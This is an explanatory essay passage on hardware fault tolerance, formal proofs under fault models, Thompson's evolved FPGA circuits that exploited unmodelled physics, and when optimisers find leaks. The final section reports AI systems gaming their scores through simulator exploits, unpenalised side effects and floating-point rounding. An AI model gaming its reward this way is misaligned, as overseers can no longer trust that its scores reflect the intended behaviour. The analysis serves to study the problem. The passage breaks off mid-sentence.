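With a voter error rate $\varepsilon$ of 1% and an input error rate $\eta$ of 5%, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. If three such outputs go into another voter, the error rate falls to 1.1%, and after more rounds it settles just above 1%. It can't fall below $\varepsilon$, because the final answer is never more reliable than the last voter. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, repeated voting moves the error rate towards 50%.

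Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error rate was at most $\varepsilon + 3\eta$. In the example, this bound is 16%, much higher than the 5% error rate at the inputs, and it rises with every round.

To get below the error rate of the last voter, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of $N$ wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each logical operation, further components push the bundle back towards all 1s or all 0s. This resembles the digital circuits described at the start, which also have a forbidden zone and amplification, but it uses the fraction of wires carrying a 1 where an ordinary circuit uses a voltage.

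He calculated that if each component erred once in 200 operations, the chance of a malfunction in one bundled operation would be about 3% with 1,000 wires and only two or three in 10 billion with 10,000. The final error rate can therefore be as low as the designer wants, but only under these conditions:

- Each component's error rate must be below a limit, about 1.07% in this design.
- The components must fail independently. Von Neumann shuffled the wires between stages to keep errors from reinforcing one another, since a circuit that feeds its output back to its input can preserve its own mistakes.
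- The machine needs an enormous number of parts. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run for eight hours between errors, he needed bundles of 14,000 wires and three times as many components per operation, or about 100 million tubes.

Von Neumann called such techniques impractical for the technology of his day. He also wrote that it was unrealistic to assume a constant error rate, and much more realistic to let failures depend on one another.

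Modern computers don't need his bundles because their parts are much more reliable. A processor running at a billion cycles a second with 100 FIT of silent errors, the rough estimate given earlier for one of Google's chips at ground level, would run for about $4 \times 10^{19}$ cycles between errors. Light redundancy, such as eight check bits for every 64 data bits, is therefore enough for most purposes, as long as the errors are of the expected kind.

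### What the proof of seL4 assumes

Most proofs about software use the simplest fault model, in which the hardware never fails. The proof of the seL4 microkernel described in *seL4*, an article in Communications of the ACM, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, the developers have since verified that the compiled machine code does what the C code specifies in some configurations, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler in those cases.

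The hardware is still on the list. seL4's statement of its assumptions requires hardware that nobody has tampered with, that runs within its operating conditions and that behaves as the formal model predicts. It also requires the following:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code, and a similar amount for other processors, are correct.
- That code manages the caches and the processor's store of address translations properly, so they don't affect what the kernel does.
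- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, are absent or don't overwrite the kernel. Their drivers therefore need verification too.
- For the proof that secrets stay secret, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers acknowledge that this last assumption is false. The proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing, so it gives no protection against Spectre. They also warn that their predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory.

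These admissions don't make the proof useless. If the proof is valid, the kernel can break its specification only when an assumption fails, so

$$P(\text{specification broken}) \le P(\text{some assumption fails})$$

If the assumptions fail on one machine in 10,000 each year, the specification fails on at most one machine in 10,000 each year. Unlike the formula for voting, this limit doesn't require failures to be independent. ECC can lower the limit by making hardware errors rarer. The proof rules out coding mistakes within its scope, which ECC can't do. But nobody can calculate the limit for an attacker who chooses when to violate the assumptions.

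### Checking that a program can survive a fault

Another approach is to include faults in the proof. *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (Perry, Mackey and colleagues, 2007) does this for particle strikes. Its programs do each important calculation twice, and special instructions compare the results before the program writes critical data. If one copy of a total is 30 and the other is 31, the hardware reports a fault instead of writing the wrong total to memory.

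The difficulty is making sure that the final program contains two separate calculations. An ordinary optimising compiler may delete the second calculation because it repeats the first. The program would still give the right answer on perfect hardware, so normal tests would pass.

Perry's team solved this with a type system, a set of rules that a tool can check without running the program, such as a rule against adding a number to a name. Their type system labels each value with the copy of the calculation it belongs to, and rejects code in which one copy could corrupt the other. Perry's thesis, *Reasoning about Software in the Presence of Transient Faults*, explains that checking the compiled code is enough, so the check would catch a compiler that deleted the second copy. The thesis develops three type systems of this kind, one of which deals with faults that make a program jump to the wrong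 instruction.

Comparing two copies of a computation can reveal an error but not which copy is right. Elsman (2007) describes an earlier system by Walker and colleagues that triples every basic operation and takes a majority vote wherever a wrong value could change which instruction runs next. Programs that pass the system's type checks give the right result despite one transient fault.

The guarantee depends on that fault model. The rules keep the two or three calculations separate in the code, but all of them may run on the same core. If that core makes the same mistake every time, as Google's faulty core did with encryption, all the copies will have the same wrong answer and the comparison will pass.

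### Rowhammer without the transistors

Rowhammer doesn't fit a model of rare, random faults, because the program affects where the flips occur. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* (Berger and Naseredini, draft of July 2026) puts this dependence into the semantics of a small programming language, meaning the mathematical rules for what its programs do. Reading a variable ordinarily leaves memory unchanged, but in this semantics each read or write of a location $x$ may also change other locations, with probabilities that the model leaves open. The model doesn't include voltages, capacitors or rows, and its only restriction on the damage is that it stays within a set $A(x)$, the potential victims of $x$.

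Bit flips can break familiar reasoning about programs. Code that should run only if `x` and `y` differ can run even after the program has just copied `y` into `x`. If the two are in adjacent rows, accessing `x` may flip a bit in `y` before the comparison. Similarly, a loop that counts down to a fixed number should always end, but a flip can increase the counter, so with some probability the loop never finishes.

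The main theorem is about physical separation, a defence that leaves unused rows between the rows that matter. Let $L$ be the set of all locations that the program uses. If

$$A(x) \cap L = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x \in L$$

then no access can damage anything the program uses. Berger and Naseredini prove that the program then behaves exactly as it would on perfect memory: after any number of steps, it has the same values in $L$, the same instructions left to run and the same history of accesses. They also prove that Rowhammer can't create new information leaks within this view of the program, though a program that already copied a secret into a public variable would still do so. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the whole argument.

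The theorem holds however often bits flip and whether or not the flips are independent. It holds even if every location in $A(x)$ changes on every access, in the most harmful pattern. In this respect it is much stronger than the arguments for ECC and voting, which fail when errors coincide.

The theorem requires $A(x)$ to be a correct map of the damage. Memory makers don't publish the layout of their chips, so someone has to find $A(x)$ by measuring each device. If the measurement misses a distant victim like those that Half-Double and ColumnDisturb revealed, the theorem remains true but doesn't apply to that chip. A larger $A(x)$ is safer but wastes more memory. For example, if protected rows must be at least three apart, a program can use only one row in three.

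In the model, the chance of a flip can depend on the current contents of memory but not on how many times the program has activated a row or when the chip last refreshed it. Berger and Naseredini expect their proof to carry over to a model that includes this history. That seems plausible for separation, since a flip that can't reach $L$ is harmless whenever it happens. But the present model can't be used to judge Target Row Refresh or per-row activation counting, because both depend on that history.

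The theorem also doesn't directly cover an attacker who hammers nearby rows from another program, because the language runs only one program. In the model, flips occur only within $A(x)$ and only when the program accesses memory, whereas a neutron can hit a protected row at any time. A computer with perfectly separated rows would therefore still need ECC.

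## How did evolved circuits come to use physics that designers had excluded?

Engineers use error correction, voting and fault-tolerant programs to make hardware behave like its abstract description. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, instead dropped the rules that engineers follow to keep digital circuits predictable, and had a computer program search for a circuit on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reports that the circuit worked, but that some of its parts affected the output without being connected to it.

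The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which contains a grid of small logic cells. Stored bits determine what each cell does and how the wiring connects it to the others, so loading different bits turns the same chip into a different circuit.

The search program was a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It scores each candidate solution in a population, chooses parents with a preference for high scores, and makes new candidates by combining the parents' data and adding a few random changes. Many such programs score circuits in a simulator, but Thompson's loaded each candidate into the FPGA and measured what it did, a method called intrinsic evolution. Circuits evolved this way can depend on anything that affects the chip, including effects that would be left out of a simulator.

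### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

An engineer with a 1 MHz clock could easily tell the two waves apart by counting ticks while the input is high, which would give about 500 for the slow wave and 50 for the fast one. But Thompson provided no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors that could measure time. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, so a signal would pass through 100 cells in a row within about half a microsecond, while even the fast wave stays high for 50 microseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

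The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells, and the search could use a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are about $10^{542}$ such strings. None of them could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

The search worked as follows:

1. The program created 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string into the FPGA and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An analogue circuit added up the output voltage over each tone.
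3. It calculated a score from these ten readings.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it chose parents by rank, with the best string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. It crossed parents with a probability of 70%, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations.

The score, or fitness, was

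$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Here $i_t$ is the reading for tone $t$, $S_1$ is the set of five 1 kHz tones, and $S_{10}$ is the set of five 10 kHz tones. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs greatly between the two frequencies. Because the formula takes the absolute value, either frequency can have the higher voltage.

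Thompson found the precise values of the constants, $k_1$ = 1/30,730.746 and $k_2$ = 1/30,527.973, by experiment. They give a score of zero to circuits that merely copy their input to their output. Such circuits are useless, but their readings were about 0.7% higher for the slow tone. When both constants were 1, that small difference gave such circuits a score that the search could not improve on.

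Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he considered only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a 1. He concluded that the score had to reward very small improvements, so the successful score measured voltage as a continuous quantity, although the goal was a digital output.

The program ran about 250,000 circuit tests. Each took five seconds, so a generation took just over four minutes and the whole run took between two and three weeks.

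### From a constant output to a working circuit

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output, and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit at various stages:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 V, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 V for 1 kHz only |
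| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The last 900 generations brought no visible change. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed, with no delay that Thompson could see.

The intermediate stages show that the circuit was not doing ordinary logic. By generation 220, the output rippled around a voltage slightly below the normal level for a 1, faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer.

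Digital designers allow feedback loops to act only at set moments, usually on a clock tick, when the voltages have settled. Thompson's search had no such restriction, and the final circuit is full of feedback loops that run continuously. The static discipline does not guarantee valid outputs for circuits like this one, so the chip was not malfunctioning.

Thompson says the restrictions exist because human designers need them. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for every interaction among its pieces of metal and silicon. Engineers instead divide a system into parts they can understand and limit how the parts affect one another. The genetic algorithm only had to measure whether a change improved the score. Thompson thought the result used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

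### The cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output. Only about half of the circuit was on such a path.

He then used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed, or "clamped", and tried another. When it could clamp no more, 32 cells were left unclamped.

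That number depends slightly on how small an effect counts. Some cells in one corner each had too small an effect for the program to detect, but clamping all of them together clearly made the circuit worse. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change, looking for occasional spikes.

A few of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Clamping most of these caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed, but clamping one severely disrupted the circuit. That cell's own output went nowhere, though two signals of the working circuit passed through the cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby.

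### How much did later analysis explain?

Thompson went on to study the circuit with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex. They found that it measures the length of each single pulse, and that it appears to work in four stages:

1. When the input goes high, it forces most of the feedback loops into fixed states within about 20 nanoseconds. For example, a 0 on one input of an AND gate blocks any loop that passes through the other.
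2. For the rest of the pulse, nothing in the circuit seems to change.
3. When the input falls, the loops are free to oscillate again. Their first 100 nanoseconds of activity depend on how long the pulse lasted.
4. Other cells turn this difference into a steady 0 or 1, and a final loop holds it until the next pulse ends.

The output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The second stage is puzzling. Suppose the output is high when either a short or a long pulse arrives. Just before the pulse ends, each cell holds the same value, 0 or 1, in both cases, yet the output then stays high in one case and goes low in the other. A description that includes only 0s and 1s would predict the same result for both, so some other physical property of the chip must carry the information about how long the pulse lasted.

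Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity during the pulse. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level. They monitored at least one signal in every loop and saw no changes, and a detector they built from two spare cells detected no brief pulses. They also ruled out heat from the circuit itself. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly gains or loses charge during the pulse. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, also call this only a possibility.

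Two further results support the view that the timing depends on this kind of chip rather than on the circuit's logic. First, the circuit failed both in simulation and when Thompson and Layzell rebuilt it from separate chips with similar delays. Second, they went back through the evolutionary record to the earliest ancestor that responded to frequency at all. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The two circuits differed only in details that should have had no effect, such as which signal went to a cell's unused input.

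They had more success with the unconnected cells, all of which were part of or beside the paths that carried signals from the oscillating loops to the rest of the circuit. The circuit depended on the exact delays along those paths. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells, so the cells probably fine-tuned the delays.

Each test during evolution lasted five seconds, so a circuit that failed once a week could have passed them all. But the analysis showed that every high pulse returns this circuit's logic to the same fixed state, which makes a fault that builds up slowly very unlikely.

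### Moving the circuit and changing its temperature

The circuit's only timing reference was the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays change with temperature. Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly from about 26 to 36 °C, the range of the chip's case temperature during evolution.

The circuit also worked with some other input frequencies. At 31 °C, its output was steady at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for frequencies below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched rapidly between the two voltages.

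Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. In the heat, the output for the fast tone occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts. In the cold, the output for the slow tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit became less reliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output was still correct most of the time.

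Thompson tested how much the circuit depended on one patch of silicon by loading the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%, but another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there. Thompson let evolution continue in the new region, and performance was perfect again after 100 generations, or about seven hours. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost some fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

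### What popular accounts get wrong

Retellings often make the circuit sound more fragile and mysterious than it was. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, reports that the circuit used 37 cells, five of them unconnected, but Thompson's figure is 32. Perhaps somebody added the five unconnected cells to a total that already included them.

The same account claims that the circuit "wasn't effective" on another chip, but Thompson and Layzell later reported reduced performance, rather than failure, on a second chip of the same model. In the original experiment, Thompson moved the circuit only to another part of the same chip, where its performance fell by 7%.

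*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, describes the circuit as working only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. This is nearly right, but it omits the ten-degree range and the mild symptoms beyond it. The collection also attributes the effect of the unconnected cells to subtle electromagnetic coupling, which Thompson had offered as only one of two possible explanations.

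Other researchers also found that evolved circuits were sensitive to physical conditions. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports circuits that evolved on FPGAs to switch on and off at a chosen frequency. Their frequencies varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. Running the transistors below their specified voltage often produced more and better solutions.

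The Bell Labs circuits also met the goal in an unintended way, by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency. This can happen when a test samples a signal too rarely. For example, at 1,000 samples a second, a 900 Hz wave produces the same pattern of samples as a 100 Hz wave.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complains that researchers cannot choose a commercial FPGA's basic components and can reach only a small part of it with test equipment. His alternative was a circuit board into which he could plug any components he liked. About 1,500 electronic switches on the board determined how the components connected, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*.

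Layzell plugged in ten transistors and ran a genetic algorithm to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator. Oscillators normally use a capacitor to set their timing, but he provided none.

Ten transistors connected at random will almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, which gave the search nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward any strong output, even noise. Bird and Layzell give the score for signals above 60 Hz as

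$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right)$$

The first term, $a$, is the average strength of the output. The second rewards frequency. The equipment measured the frequency 20 times over two milliseconds, and $f$ is the average, $f_{\min}$ the lowest and $f_{\max}$ the highest of these measurements. Dividing $f_{\min}$ by $f_{\max}$ reduces the score of an unsteady signal. A signal at or below 60 Hz scored only $a$.

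The constant $k$ made the second term equal to 3 for a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal. Suppose that a circuit doesn't oscillate, but amplifies a signal from outside that wanders between 16 and 24 kHz, with an average of 20 kHz. The second term is then

$$3 \times \frac{20}{25} \times \frac{16}{24} = 1.6$$

The circuit would earn more than half of the available reward for frequency without producing any frequency of its own.

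Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, which came within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other runs produced circuits that scored well but did not oscillate stably. Their outputs were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals had stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score.

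The copper tracks on the circuit board seem to have served as the radio's aerial. They led to an open switch, so almost no current could flow and even a very weak signal could affect the voltage. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when somebody put a hand near the board, and fell again if that person was electrically earthed.

This is good evidence that the circuits were sensitive to electric fields around them. The evidence that the signals came from the computers is less direct, because Bird and Layzell do not report testing this by switching the computers off.

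The experimenters had tried to exclude outside signals. They ignored frequencies up to 60 Hz to avoid picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. They had also chosen a frequency meter that would not give false readings by sampling a signal too rarely, as the Bell Labs test had. Both precautions worked against the problems the experimenters had anticipated.

### Oscilloscopes and soldering irons

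Even the genuine oscillators were hard to explain. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by up to 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the unintended capacitance they expected the board to have, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The board's switches probably contribute, because each has a little resistance, capacitance and inductance.

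In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. An oscilloscope draws a tiny current from the circuit it measures. The circuits had evolved with the oscilloscope attached and had come to depend on it as a path to 0 volts. When Layzell added a resistor to a simulation to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked.

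Other oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Disconnecting the iron briefly disturbed the power supply despite extensive filtering, and this disturbance apparently stopped the circuits. They didn't need the iron to run, because after Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off.

The circuit could not restart by itself because it depended on how it had been loaded. It failed to oscillate if the computer set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the original order left some charge in the right place, and that the disturbance removed it. The switch settings alone therefore did not fully describe the circuit.

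Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor like the radio, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences to include. For example, a simulation could reproduce the oscilloscope's effect, but only after Layzell had discovered that the instrument mattered. The limit is practical rather than logical, since someone could in principle simulate the whole laboratory.

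Bird and Layzell knew of only one device earlier than their evolved radio that had built its own sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of iron grew between the electrodes. He increased the current whenever the threads responded as he wanted. After about half a day, they could distinguish a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one.

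### Evolving circuits that work elsewhere

Thompson saw evolved circuits' dependence on one chip and one temperature as the main obstacle to using them in practice. To overcome it, he planned to vary the conditions during evolution, using about ten FPGAs from different batches with different temperatures and supply voltages. The program would test each candidate on all of them at once, so the search would take no longer.

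Suppose one circuit scores 100% on the first chip but 20% on the other nine, while a second circuit scores 90% on all ten. A search that uses only the first chip will rank the first circuit higher. If the search averages the scores from all ten chips, the first circuit gets 28% and the second gets 90%.

Such a search selects against circuits that rely on anything that differs between the tests, but circuits can still use unusual physics if it is present in every test. If all ten chips were on the same bench, for example, a circuit could depend on a radio signal that reached them all. Thompson warned that success was uncertain, because no experiment can cover every combination of conditions.

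He created a controlled environment of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron. He discussed the approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and returned to the problem with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). According to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter's *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), he concluded in 1998 that the conditions in which a circuit evolves are critical to whether it keeps working afterwards.

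### The 2021 revival

This kind of research on FPGAs largely stopped around 2000. Whitley and colleagues blame Xilinx for discontinuing its XC6200 series. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit in that series did, but manufacturers of later FPGAs kept this information secret. Others in the field have put more weight on how long the experiments took and how hard it was to evolve larger circuits.

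The work became possible again after Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser worked out the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, and presented it in 2015. Whitley's team used 96 of the chip's cells.

The researchers first checked how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, in which a signal passed through all 96 cells in turn, and loaded it into four chips at room temperature. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. This variation is harmless in a normal digital design, whose clock allows for the slowest case, but it matters in a circuit that uses the delays to keep time.

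The team then evolved an oscillator, with a score of

$$\frac{1}{|f - n|}$$

where $f$ is the target number of pulses per second and $n$ the number the equipment counted. The best score rose slowly to 0.25 over 70 generations, and then jumped to 1 within about five more. The jump looks dramatic on a graph, but under this formula it is only the difference between missing the target by four pulses a second and missing it by one.

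On an oscilloscope, the winning circuit's output was erratic. The voltage stayed high with irregular dips, and the frequency was sometimes as much as 100 Hz off target, which would earn a score of 0.01. The circuit therefore probably got its top score in a lucky one-second test. The researchers suggest that one second may be too short to reward a steady signal.

This circuit was much less portable than Thompson's. The team loaded it into three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up. It recovered each time the chip returned to its normal temperature. The popular claim that evolved circuits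 fail on other chips fits this oscillator better than it fits Thompson's circuit, the usual example, although one circuit on three chips is a very small sample.

### Later work

A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported that evolution had again produced a tone discriminator, this time on an iCE40. The method could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as fast as earlier methods. Whitley's team had needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit, so loading the 250,000 circuits of a run like Thompson's would take ten days, not counting the tests. At 130 times that speed, it would take about two hours.

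Researchers have also tried materials that nobody had designed as circuits. *Evolution in Materio* describes an attempt to make a material distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Some runs failed, but at least one succeeded. New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes similar work with carbon nanotubes at the University of Durham in 2014.

A manufacturer can't mass-produce an evolved circuit that works on only one chip. But the circuit may still be useful if the search can run again on each chip, or whenever conditions change. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explored this approach in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), for electronics that have to survive extreme heat on space missions.

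Evolutionary search has also worked on chips with an ordinary digital design. Small manufacturing differences can make clock signals reach parts of a chip at slightly different times. Whitley and colleagues cite a 2006 project in which Takahashi and others used a genetic algorithm to correct this timing after the chips were made. The algorithm adjusted each chip for its own imperfections, so the settings did not have to work on any other chip.

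## When does an optimiser find and use a leak?

An optimiser is any procedure that tries out candidates, measures how well they do and moves towards those that score best. Thompson's genetic algorithm was one, and so is the training of most modern AI systems. Thompson's tone discriminator and Layzell's radio both depended on physics that engineers normally exclude. There is a general argument for expecting this:

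1. The search responds only to the measured score, not to how a candidate earned it.
2. The real system can do things that its designers' model leaves out.
3. Some of those things raise the score.
4. The search can reach them through the changes it is able to make.

If all four are true, the search will tend to produce candidates that rely on behaviour outside the model, even without any preference for leaks. Suppose that 5% of the changes that raise the score rely on such behaviour, and that the final candidate contains 50 score-raising changes. If each is an independent draw, the chance that none of them relies on such behaviour is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

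### How well do the premises hold?

Almost by definition, a search responds only to the measured score, but people choose what to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, includes a neural network that learned to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the researchers not to use the method again. The score rewarded control of the plasma but did not penalise strain. The researchers took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it.

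All real hardware can do more than its models allow, but engineers design digital hardware to keep most of the extra behaviour out of reach. Thompson's search got round this by wiring logic gates into arbitrary loops, where they no longer behaved as logic gates. Bird and Layzell list three properties a device needs before selection can turn it into a new kind of sensor: it must be in the physical world, its components must have no fixed roles, and its components must be sensitive to a wide range of influences.

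An ordinary processor has only the first of these. A program can choose instructions and data, but it can't rewire the gates. The physical effects it can influence or detect are mostly timing, power, heat and occasional errors. A search over programs may therefore not behave like a search over circuits.

Behaviour that the model omits also won't necessarily raise the score. For example, a bit flip in the middle of a calculation is far more likely to spoil the result than to improve it.

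### Four conditions

A search can select for a physical effect only if the effect is present during the test, so the search has to score candidates on the real device.

There also has to be a path of small improvements. Suppose that a useful effect depends on 40 particular bits of Thompson's 1,800-bit string. If the score doesn't change until all 40 are right, a random string has about a one in a trillion chance of success. But suppose that each correct bit raises the score a little, and that the search flips one random bit at a time and keeps the improvements. Even if all 40 bits start out wrong, the expected number of tests is only

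$$1800 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{40}\right) \approx 7{,}700$$

Thompson's run included about 250,000 tests.

The effect must also be stable enough to recur. A neutron that flips a bit might raise one candidate's score by chance, but the candidate's descendants won't inherit that advantage. Thompson ruled out another kind of temporary advantage by resetting the chip before every test, which cleared any conditions left over from the previous circuit.

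Rowhammer's flips recur, but an optimiser can't reach them through small improvements, because a program that stops just short of the threshold gets the same score as one that never hammers a row. A blind search is therefore unlikely to discover Rowhammer unless its candidates already access memory intensively for some other reason.

Finally, the conditions must not vary in a way that penalises dependence on the effect. Suppose that a candidate using a leak scores $G$ points more than its best rival when the effect is present, and $L$ points fewer when it is absent. If the effect is present in a fraction $p$ of the tests, a search that averages the scores will favour the leak when

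$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the earlier ten-chip example, the specialised circuit scored 10 points more than its rival on one chip and 70 fewer on each of the others. It would outscore its rival overall only if the effect were present in more than 87.5% of the tests. The effect is present in all of the tests when only that one chip is used, but in 10% of them when all ten are used. Bird and Layzell draw a parallel with organisms, which can specialise efficiently where their environment hardly varies.

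### A simulator has leaks of its own

Testing candidates in a simulator prevents a search from using unmodelled physics, but the search can then use the simulator's mistakes. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek, and each team found a trick that wouldn't work for a real robot. The hiders learned to push a ramp through a wall at a particular angle, so that the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground.

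The same thing happens when the simulator is a neural network. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to imitate the video game *Doom* and a second to play inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a strategy would fail in the real game, usually because it led to situations the imitation had not learned to predict.

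Bigger searches can make this worse. Suppose every candidate would really score 50, and the simulator adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 to each score. The best of 1,000 candidates will appear to score about 66, and the best of a million about 74, because choosing the highest score also selects the largest positive error. Both will score 50 on the real device.

### A linear network that wasn't linear

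The way computers represent numbers lies between pure software and physics, and OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) exploited it deliberately. A linear layer of a neural network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In exact arithmetic, any stack of such layers is equivalent to a single one, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute anything new.

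Computer arithmetic isn't exact, though. The smallest positive normal number in the 32-bit floating-point format, $m$, is $2^{-126}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Some software replaces any result closer to zero than $m$ with zero, and then the order of an addition matters. The exact sum of $2.5m$, $-1.6m$ and $m$ is $1.9m$. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it gets $0.9m$, replaces that with zero and returns $m$. If it adds the last two first, it gets $-0.6m$, replaces that with zero and returns $2.5m$.

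OpenAI scaled down the values inside a linear network far enough for this to happen. With standard training and ordinary arithmetic, a linear network correctly classified 94% of the handwritten digits in the training set and 92% in the test set. The rescaled network, which OpenAI trained by another method, classified over 99% and 96.7%. A truly linear network can't do better than the best single layer, whatever the training method, so the improvement is good evidence that the network was using the rounding.

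The search exploited the number format and the software's rule for tiny values. The hardware worked as specified, and a perfect simulated processor with the same rule would give the same result. The researchers had also set the scale, so the search didn't find the leak unaided.

### Why the training method matters

The experiment does show which kinds of search can find such an effect. Standard training uses backpropagation, which calculates from the network's formulas how a small change in each weight would affect the score. Those formulas treat addition as exact. According to them, raising a sum from $0.9m$ to $1.1m$ raises the output by $0.2m$, but the actual output jumps from 0 to $1.1m$.

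OpenAI used evolution strategies instead. This method makes random changes to the weights, runs the network and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) compares the method to simple hill-climbing and notes that it doesn't need backpropagation. Because the method measures what the computer actually does, its estimates include the jump.

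A sceptic could object that the argument about leaks doesn't apply to most AI training, because backpropagation provides no gradient through hardware effects that the formulas omit. The objection is a good one for models trained on a fixed collection of text or images. Hardware effects can disturb such training, as defective processors do, but the calculated gradient doesn't point towards using them.

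Reinforcement learning is different because the score can come from outside the formulas. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that a model produces output $a$, and let $R$ be the score that $a$ receives. A basic method adjusts the model's weights in the direction of the average of

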